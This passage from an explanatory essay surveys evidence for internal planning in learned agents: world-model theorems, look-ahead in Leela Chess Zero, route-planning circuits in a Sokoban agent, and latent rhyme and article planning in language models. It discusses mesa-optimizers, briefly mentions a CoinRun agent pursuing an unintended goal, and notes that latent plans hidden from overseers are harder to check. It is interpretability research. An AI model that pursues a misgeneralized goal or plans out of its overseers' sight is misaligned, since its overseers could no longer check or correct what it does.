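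Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as part of its input, and always acts the same way given the same goal and history. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then an observer who sees only which actions the agent picks for which goals can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The estimate is off by at most

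$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.25 if n is 10 and about 0.02 if n is 1,000.

The proof works by giving the agent choices that depend on a probability. Suppose a door opens 70 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it. The robot can press a green button, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or a red button, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot presses red when k is 50 and green when k is 90, and switches near 70. An observer who finds the switching point learns the door's probability from the robot's choices alone.

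The requirement for multi-step goals is essential, because Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action even if its choices place no useful limit on these probabilities. Even an agent with long-term goals may have learned little about rare events, because the error can be large compared with a small probability.

Real agents don't succeed at every goal, so the researchers also tested less reliable agents, which they trained in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the environment's rules with a low average error if the agent did well on average at long goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and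 to environments that they can't fully see, and showed that a narrower range of goals is enough. The estimate from a randomised agent is less accurate, and δ has to be below one half.

Neither theorem shows that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it. An impossibly large table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet their conditions, since an observer could work out the same probabilities from the table. So an agent that handles varied long-term goals must acquire the knowledge a planner needs, but it may not use that knowledge to compare plans when it acts.

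### Supplying the search instead

If search is useful, engineers could program it themselves so that a network doesn't need to learn it. Hubinger and colleagues propose "hard-coded optimization", in which engineers write the search and the learned part provides only the objective. The stronger the programmed search, the less a learned search should add.

Their toy model doesn't support this by itself. If a programmed search adds h bits of work in every situation, the total becomes (P − f(x))/N + x + h. The best x stays the same because h doesn't depend on x. The proposal also has to assume that the programmed search would find most of what a learned search would find, making the learned one redundant.

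That may be wrong if the two searches help each other. If AlphaZero's network can look two moves beyond each position it evaluates, the tree search in effect reaches two moves deeper with the same number of simulations.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine, provides a test of the proposal because it combines a programmed tree search with a learned network, as AlphaZero does. If a programmed search removed the need for a learned one, the network would probably only apply heuristics.

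*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied this network with the tree search switched off. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads move information between squares.

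They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White gives up a knight by moving it to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should matter even though no piece moves there until the third move, counting both sides.

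To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered copy of each board, usually by adding, removing or moving a piece. They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela's answer but little effect on the weaker network's. Then they replaced Leela's activations for one square in one layer at a time with those from the altered board. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square had an average effect equivalent to lowering the right move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The next most important square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to 37 per cent.

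They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. When they set the single number that controls this transfer to zero, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together did much less harm.

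Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the researchers stopped these heads from carrying information away from the third move's landing square, the probability of the right move fell by at least as much in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. This suggests that the network computes what the piece could do from its future square. A probe could also read the third move's landing square from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights, so most of the accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned.

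This is strong evidence of look-ahead, because the interventions changed the network's choice in the way we would expect if it were looking ahead. But Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't show that the network searches by comparing several lines. They also chose difficult tactical puzzles that the network had solved, so we can't infer from their results how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

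### Does the network compare different lines?

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer puzzles and found effects from the fifth and seventh moves. The probe was much less accurate for the seventh move, which seems to be close to the network's limit. The same head in layer 12 carried information back from these later moves, particularly in positions that led to checkmate.

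Cruz also looked for evidence that the network compares lines of play. He collected 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly split between two good lines, A and B. Disrupting the square of B's first move made the network more likely to choose A, as expected, since the probabilities of all moves add up to one. But disrupting the square of B's *third* move often had the same effect. The network's choice between two immediate moves therefore depended partly on what could happen later in each line.

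A newer Leela network shows a similar pattern. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into features, which are patterns of activation that often correspond to something a chess player would recognise. They weakened the features one at a time and recorded which moves became more or less likely. The features behind competing moves formed largely separate, parallel pathways.

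These results suggest that the network follows a few lines of play at once, scores each first move and compares the scores in its output layer. That would be a small search with a fixed width and depth, very different from a tree that grows wherever the position looks promising. It is also roughly what we would expect from the objection about how much computation search takes. The evidence is still incomplete, because Cruz says he can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching and his test covers only positions with two nearly equal choices.

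The network's final move doesn't always follow its look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have chosen after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final output didn't. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. The later layers had shifted towards safer moves, but most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the activations away from concern with the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

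With enough simulations, Leela's tree search also found the right moves. So the programmed search corrected mistakes that the network's learned planning didn't prevent, but it hadn't stopped the network from learning to look ahead.

### Why copying a search rewards looking ahead

Leela's training helps explain this result. As in AlphaZero, the move probabilities are supposed to match the search's visit counts. Suppose the search makes 800 visits, of which 720 go to a sacrifice and 80 to a quiet move, because the sacrifice forces checkmate two moves later. Training measures the mismatch with a quantity called cross-entropy,

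$$L = -\sum_a q(a)\ln p(a)$$

where q(a) is the search's share of visits to move a and p(a) is the network's probability. A network that dislikes sacrifices and gives this one only 5 per cent has a loss of about 2.70. A network that gives it 90 per cent has a loss of about 0.33. Training therefore rewards the network for predicting what the search will find, and it can do that by noticing the checkmate itself.

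In AlphaZero's training this process repeats, and the visit counts reflect deeper tactics as the network improves. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from games by an earlier Leela model, but it was also trained to match the results of a search. In this kind of system, building in a planner means training the network to imitate the planner's output.

Sandmann and colleagues see a similar process in the training of reasoning language models. The model writes several chains of thought for a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the words in successful chains more likely. The model learns to produce on the first try what it previously found by trying several times.

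Chess also shows how much of a search's strength a network can learn. In 2024, Google DeepMind published an agent that learned from the evaluations of the Stockfish chess engine. It played without a tree search, scoring the position after each legal move. The agent became known for "grandmaster-level" chess, but *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) argues that this label goes beyond the evidence. The agent's rating was 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, but only 2299 in a tournament against other programs.

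Newer networks do better, and they also improve engines that search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network with 191 million weights that learned from Leela and can play without search. Versions of Leela that combined this network with tree search won several elite tournaments in which Stockfish also played. A better network and a programmed search evidently complement each other, so an engineer who wants the strongest chess program has little reason to keep the network from looking ahead.

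A network trained to copy a search still plays worse than the search. Miłosz and colleagues point out that the search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't search, and that such a player will reach different positions from one who can. They trained Leela's network further by having it play against itself without a tree search, while penalising it for neglecting moves that the original network rated highly. Its accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent on 100,000 puzzles, and from 77 to 81 per cent on checkmates in four moves.

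Without this kind of penalty, self-play made the network better at short checkmates and much worse at long ones. For checkmates in five, its typical probability of playing out the whole solution fell to 7 per cent of its original value. The extra training lasted only about two thousand steps, so it doesn't show what longer training would do. But it suggests that rewarding a network for winning isn't always enough to preserve the deep lines it learned from a search.

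Leela counts against the general claim that a programmed search removes the pressure to learn one. It is a less direct test of what Hubinger and colleagues proposed, because their network would supply only the objective, while Leela's also suggests moves and learns to copy the search. Engineers could follow the proposal more closely by training a network only to score positions. They could also keep the network small, as Stockfish's developers do for speed, leaving it less room for look-ahead. Even then, a network trained to predict who will win would be more accurate if it could spot a checkmate two moves away.

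The studies of Leela's look-ahead all used networks that had learned from a search, so they can't separate the effect of that training from the demands of chess. A cleaner test would train two copies of the same network, one to match a search's visit counts and the other without any search, and compare how far each looks ahead.

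## What has been found inside agents trained without a planner?

Leela's network learned by copying a search, but the DRC learned the puzzle Sokoban from rewards alone. Researchers have since traced how the DRC works out a route before it moves, in some places down to individual weights.

A Sokoban level is a grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it, as long as the square beyond is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner can't be moved again. The agent earns 1 point for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target. It also loses a fraction of a point, usually 0.1 or 0.01, for every step. The standard training set has 900,000 levels, and researchers test the agent on levels it has never seen.

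The usual DRC has three layers with 32 channels each. Each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board, so the network in effect keeps 96 maps of the level. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, in passes called ticks, and the maps carry over from one move to the next. It has about 1.3 million weights. Guez and colleagues found that it solved 99 per cent of new levels after a billion steps of training. ATreeC, a network with layers designed to imitate a tree search, solved 57 per cent.

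### Time to think

The first signs of planning came from the agent's behaviour. Guez and colleagues made a trained agent wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave its network more time to compute before the board changed. This raised its success by about 5 per cent on medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker agent had failed ten times. A simpler network that had memory but no map-like layout didn't improve.

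*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports a similar gain of 4.7 per cent from six extra steps, and a reason for it. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, the agent without it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes.

The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. The researchers counted 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five moves. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. In another test, the researchers replaced a cycle with a wait of the same length. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then took the same path as before for 30 moves or more. This suggests that the cycles mattered mainly because they gave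 the agent extra time.

They also trained versions of the agent that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more these agents waited instead of walking in circles, but the total number of steps they spent on the two stayed about the same.

These results are consistent with planning but don't prove it. A network might instead need a few ticks to fill its memory with useful facts about the board, and then apply heuristics to them. To rule this out, researchers had to look for a plan inside the network.

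### A plan in the form of a map

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner in Sokoban would track, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it, if either ever happens. For each of these two facts, they trained a probe to choose between up, down, left, right and never, using only the square's 32 activations in one layer. Such a probe has 160 weights, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself.

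The probes were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a probe raises false alarms or misses real cases. In the second layer, the probe for boxes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. On the raw board, the same kind of probe scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Even when it also read the eight neighbouring squares, it scored only about 0.4.

The agent's plan looks more like a map with arrows on it than a numbered list with one entry for each upcoming move. It shows where each box will go, but often leaves open which box the agent will push first. Probes for a numbered list did only slightly better on the network's activations than on the raw board, although the probes on the activations had 64 times as many weights.

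When Bush and colleagues drew these arrows tick by tick, they saw the plan change. In one level, the first planned route for a box ran down through a corridor to the nearest target. It was short, but the box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that left the corridor open replaced the short one. In other levels, two boxes were initially assigned to the same target, and then one was reassigned. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time.

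These examples are the paper's main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. They are weaker evidence than the probe results, because the authors picked them and built most of the levels by hand. A broader test over 1,000 levels supports them, as the arrows became steadily better at predicting the agent's later actions while it waited through 15 extra ticks. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* links this improvement to the pacing. The plan's F1 score was 51 per cent when a cycle began, against 68 per cent at comparable moments, and it rose about 60 per cent faster per step during cycles than at other times.

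### Steering the agent

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows the map by changing the map. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short route or a long one. Without interference, it chose the short route. The researchers then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for moving along the long route to the activations at the start of that route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent went the long way and still solved the level. As a baseline, they repeated the experiment with vectors from untrained probes.

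| Layer changed | Agent takes the long path | With random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's path. Apparently, almost any disturbance on the short path can drive the agent off it. The trained vectors still did much better, most clearly in the third layer. The result for boxes in the first layer is the least convincing.

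Bush and colleagues also used the method to help the agent. They built 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor. If the agent pushes the box onto the target straight away, it blocks its own path to another box inside the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels unaided, but it solved most of them when given time to think before moving. When the researchers instead inserted an arrow for pushing the first box aside, or one for moving the agent into the corridor, it could solve levels it had failed before. The arrows had much the same effect as thinking time, as one would expect if the agent uses that time to work out these arrows itself.

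Steering is harder on difficult standard levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that changing a box's planned direction produced the desired push in 49 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The changes tended to fail when the new push would have trapped the box. When the researchers forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. This suggests that the network keeps checking its plan, although the researchers note that they changed only one square at a time and left contradictory information on the others.

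Plans and planning-like behaviour also appeared together in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the two kinds of arrows and how many more of 1,000 levels it solved with five thinking steps than without them. The two measures rose together. Both could have risen because the agent was improving at the game in general, but the correlation and the steering results together make a coincidence unlikely.

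### How the network draws a route

Probes can show that a plan exists without showing how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They looked at all 96 channels of a trained DRC and found that many were already maps of planned moves, which they call path channels. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Twenty channels hold moves for boxes, ten hold moves for the agent, and 29 combine several directions.

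The network fills in these maps with kernels, small blocks of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values of that square and its neighbours. The network applies the same kernel to every square. In a simplified example, a corridor has squares numbered 1 to 7, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6. To deliver the box, the agent has to push it right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5, so those squares should end up with high values in the "box right" channel.

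The network builds the box's route from both ends. One set of kernels responds to the picture of the board and marks square 2, where the box is, and square 5, from which a push would put the box on the target. Plan extension kernels then extend the route from each end. A forward kernel passes the activation on square 2 to square 3, because a push to the right from 2 moves the box to 3. A backward kernel passes the activation on square 5 to square 4, because a push from 4 moves the box to 5. The two halves now meet, completing the route. Other kernels add turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.

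These kernels amount to part of a world model because they encode where a box will be after a push, although nobody designed them to. The network also learned to put negative values on walls and other points where a route has to stop, which keeps the plan from running past the target or into an obstacle.

The negative values also let the network abandon a bad route. The kernels that extend a route spread both positive and negative values, so a negative value at a dead end spreads back along the squares that led there and cancels them. Taufeeque and colleagues followed this on a 20 by 20 board. The route growing back from the target went straight on at a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative value from the wall then spread back and weakened the route at the junction, which allowed the other branch to grow until it met the route coming from the box. When the researchers made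 the values at the wall positive, the network's route went straight through the wall.

If two good routes remain, the network chooses one through what the researchers call winner-takes-all selection. At each square, the channels for different directions reduce one another's activation, so a small difference soon grows until only the stronger option remains. The researchers tested this on a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes were active at first, but within about two moves only one was. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

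Only the channels for the near future, up to about ten moves ahead, compete this way. Long-term channels hold moves that are roughly 10 to 50 steps away. If one box has to move right across a square and another has to move down across it later, the second move stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the first.

Finally, the network turns the map into a move. The agent's channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. Four more channels pick out the arrow on the agent's square, and another four spread it across the board, where the output layer reads it.

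### Checking the explanation

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their channel labels by setting the stored values of certain channels to zero before each move. The network then had to recompute those values from the current board, so the channels could no longer carry a plan from one move to the next. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels could explain part of this gap, so they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3 per cent.

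They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. The table includes the best results from the earlier probes for comparison.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread across the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
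| Box moves, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent moves, using a probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least relevant to planning, because those channels come just before the output and hold only the next move. The 86.3 per cent score for box channels is better evidence, because these channels hold the route. The agent's own channels score lower partly because they affect its moves only when it isn't pushing a box.

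The test of backtracking gave mixed results. Across 512 levels, the researchers looked for moments when part of a route faded next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This stopped the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent in the short-term channels. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as the competition between directions.

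The first network's solution could have been unusual, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. They labelled the channels automatically, using a method that had reproduced their own labels for the first network moderately well (an F1 score of 0.74). All four networks had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extended routes in both directions, and most showed the winner-takes-all competition between routes. In the original network, this competition appeared very early, after about 19 million of its 2 billion training steps.

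The explanation also led to a fix for the original DRC's failure on long zigzag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more, which it can't solve however much computation time it is given. Activation in the path channels faded as a route grew, because training had only required routes that fit on a small board. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the maps by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25 squares without further training. With a factor of 1.4, the plan could become chaotic on a large board.

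The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't know what makes it switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change its plan for no apparent reason.

The DRC meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning. It forms routes, discards those that hit an obstacle in its partial world model, and acts on the rest.

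### Is this agent a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and conclude that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer. If they are right, agents of this kind exist. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a mesa-optimizer must have both a search and an internal objective.

The evidence for search is fairly good. The network keeps several partial routes active at once, and obstacles and competition remove all but one. Some of the same researchers had earlier concluded the opposite, with low confidence, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They had looked for a number representing the value of each plan and found none. The time the agent needed for a level also didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The later work suggests they may have found no such number because the network doesn't store a plan's score separately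 from the plan.

In this account, the score is the strength of the activation along the route. Taufeeque and colleagues compare it to a value function for actions. Targets produce positive values and obstacles produce negative ones. These values spread along the route, and the agent takes the route with the stronger activation. Training subtracted 0.1 from the agent's reward for every step, so a long route should have scored lower than a short one, but they found no such penalty in the activations.

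The agent still normally takes short routes, because the kernels complete them sooner. In the simplified corridor, each round of the kernels adds one square to each end of a route, so a route of 7 pushes joins up after three rounds and a route of 13 after six. By then the agent has usually settled on the short route. Similarly, water flooding a maze from the exit reaches the entrance by the shortest corridor first, although nothing measures the corridors.

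To separate the effect of a route's length from how quickly the network completes it, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When each lacked its last two squares, the agent chose the longer route, which arrived with the stronger activation. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The researchers call the lack of a penalty for longer routes benign. In this game it is, because the six extra pushes lose only about 0.6 points, while finishing the level earns 10, and the agent made this mistake only because the researchers had tampered with its memory.

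The same experiment is also a reason to doubt that the agent has an objective in the strict sense. An objective should give a plan the same score however the system arrived at it. The two routes were the same in both tests, but which one won depended on how much of each was already in place. Activation strength also depends on how many corners a route has, and the original network broke ties in favor of "down" over "right". Activation strength therefore reflects how the network built a plan as well as how good the plan is.

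The aim of getting boxes onto targets has a clearer place in the network. Some channels mark the targets, and the network builds routes backward from them. The marked targets determine which plans the network builds, but it doesn't appear to use them afterwards to rate the finished plans. The DRC meets a loose reading of the definition, which requires only that something inside the network represents the goal and steers the choice between plans. A strict reading requires a measure that could rank any plan the network is given, and researchers haven't shown that the DRC has one.

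The argument about risk depends less on the label than on what the agent would do if its goal were wrong. Training and testing both rewarded putting boxes on targets, so these experiments don't show the DRC skilfully pursuing a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did. They do support Mikulik's case for looking inside. Anyone who only watched the DRC would conclude that it prefers short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict when that preference would fail because they knew it came from the order in which routes were completed.

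### Beyond one network and one puzzle

The DRC is unusually well suited to Sokoban. Its channels have the same layout as the board, and its kernels act on neighbouring squares, just as a push does. A different network might not have learned the same method, or any method of planning.

Bush and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on a ResNet, a common type of image network, with 24 blocks of layers and no memory, so it has to work out its plan afresh before every move. The probes for boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and those for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth, as if the network first planned where the boxes should go and then how to get behind them. Steering worked very well in the first block, although the researchers had to multiply the probe vectors by four. In two of the four levels they illustrated in detail, the network had a working plan by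 the tenth block. They call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that a network can learn to plan in Sokoban without repeated ticks or memory.

A DRC was also trained on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The ghosts' movements make the future less certain than in Sokoban, where only the agent moves anything. The only evidence from this game is early results from probes.

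ForageWorld is even less like a puzzle. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built this simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares for *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. The agent sees only a 9-by-11 window. It has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators, and is rewarded for keeping its health and supplies above half. Its network has a memory of 512 numbers with no map-like layout. The trained agents first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. They tended to avoid places where they had met predators.

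The researchers could also predict from the network's memory, with better than chance accuracy, where an agent would be 50 to 100 steps later. They describe this as a capacity for long-range planning, but the predictions could come from a record of the agent's present position, without any plan. For example, an agent near the eastern edge of a closed area will probably be further west 100 steps later. The researchers had also trained the network to report its current position, and when they removed this task, they could no longer predict the agent's future position better than chance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe no experiment in which they changed the supposed plan and watched the agent change course, so their case for planning is much weaker than the one for Sokoban.

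Bush and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Small grid worlds leave out much of what the arguments about dangerous planners depend on. Neither Sokoban nor chess, for example, contains an off switch or an overseer. The goal of a Sokoban level is also visible on the board, so researchers knew where to look. They could guess that a planner would store directions for each square, and check the guess with a probe of 160 weights. An agent that works with text or computer code has no board to divide into squares, so researchers have to find out what the parts of its plans are before they can test for them.

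## Do language models plan internally, beyond what they write?

A language model can write a plan in its chain of thought, such as a list of steps for fixing a bug, or it can plan in its activations and write only the result, which is called latent planning. Overseers can read a written plan, whether or not they can trust it, but to find a latent plan they have to examine the network. So that they know what to look for, researchers have mostly studied sentences in which a later word determines an earlier one.

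### Two conditions for latent planning

The words "Someone who handles financial records is" naturally continue with "an accountant". The model has to write the article first, but the right article depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use cases like this to define latent planning. They require an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

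1. It causes the model to write that word, at least two tokens ahead (forward planning).
2. It causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

A representation of "accountant" meets both conditions if removing it makes the model less likely to write "accountant" and less likely to write "an".

Reading the future word from the activations isn't enough to show planning. A probe might find "accountant" before the model writes "an", but the model might choose the article without using "accountant", and use it only to pick the noun. Hanna and Ameisen give a similar example with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the second condition fails.

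They also gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals the model would choose, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in most layers. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to that animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. The models still had access to the rest of the original prompt and apparently chose the animal mostly from that. The words before the animal didn't prepare for a particular one either, since "a small, curious" could describe many animals besides a fox.

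### A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic published the first strong causal evidence that a language model plans internally. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete a rhyming couplet. The model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

To test whether the model planned its rhyme or wrote a sensible line and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, the researchers broke its activations into features, as Lin and colleagues did with the chess network. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

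When they then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words before it changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit." In the original line, the "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which introduces the comparison with a rabbit. So the representation met both conditions.

The researchers could make the model write towards a word that didn't rhyme. They inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. In the carrot poem, steering changed the last word only when they applied it at the line break.

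Anthropic's researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan its rhymes or the method missed some plans. Anthropic warned that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on a private model. Later studies therefore used models with published weights.

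### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. They wrote descriptions of 458 professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", which is much more common in English. The largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, and the 4-billion and 8-billion models fell in between.

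The planning features were found using transcoders, which are extra networks trained to reproduce part of the model's computation using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an".

When the researchers set the planning features to zero, the models became less likely to choose "an" where they had chosen it correctly. When they multiplied the features by five in cases the models had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change had much effect where "a" was right, because the models write "a" by default. Strengthening randomly chosen features didn't help.

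The boost also worked in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they have at least the beginnings of the same mechanism. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly wrote "an".

These results could also have a simpler explanation, in which the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, without the model first working out which article the noun needs. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the other features could change, so it depends partly on intermediate features that select the article.

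The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word. That explanation is less plausible for another of their tasks, in which some dogs leave and the model has to write how many remain. If four of five dogs leave, it should write "is" before "1". Models with at least 8 billion weights did this correctly, but smaller ones often wrote "are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb.

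The ability didn't carry over well to Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender. Even the 14-billion-parameter model chose the less common article, "la", in fewer than 60 per cent of the cases that needed it. It had few active planning features, and changing them made little difference. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan for one task at a time, starting with common ones.

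### Rhymes in open models

Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead than choosing an article such as "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent of them with an exact rhyme. It mostly seemed to improvise. It began the second line with little sign of a plan, and near the end, features that detect the approaching line ending caused it to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

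The researchers tested the two conditions separately. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for that line's rhyme and strengthened the features for a different rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence that it plans ahead.

The test for backward planning used the second lines written with and without this change, with the last word of each deleted. The model then completed them while being steered towards the new rhyme. If the changed lines had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have found it more often when completing them than when completing the original lines. It did equally well on both, so there was little sign of backward planning.

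The researchers did find some planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they added such features to models' activations during simple stories, larger models sometimes wrote whole phrases that led up to the chosen word, such as "had a recurring dream".

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where models store the rhyme. They tested 14 models with up to 70 billion weights from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest models of all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line.

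They then checked whether the models used this information. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and replaced some of its activations with those from the same line ending in "fear". If the second line now rhymed with "fear", the inserted activations had influenced the choice of rhyme. The table shows how often the rhyme changed this way when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

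| Model | New rhyme after a change at the last word | New rhyme after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Changing a single layer there was enough to redirect 63 per cent of its rhymes. The other models kept using the last word of the first line, although most of the largest ones also had readable rhyme information at the line break.

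Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, which copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. Changing only what these heads carried along that path redirected 57 per cent of the rhymes. These percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, and the uncertainty range for the 63 per cent is 48 to 78 per cent. The experiment measured only the final rhyme, so it tests the first condition but not the second.

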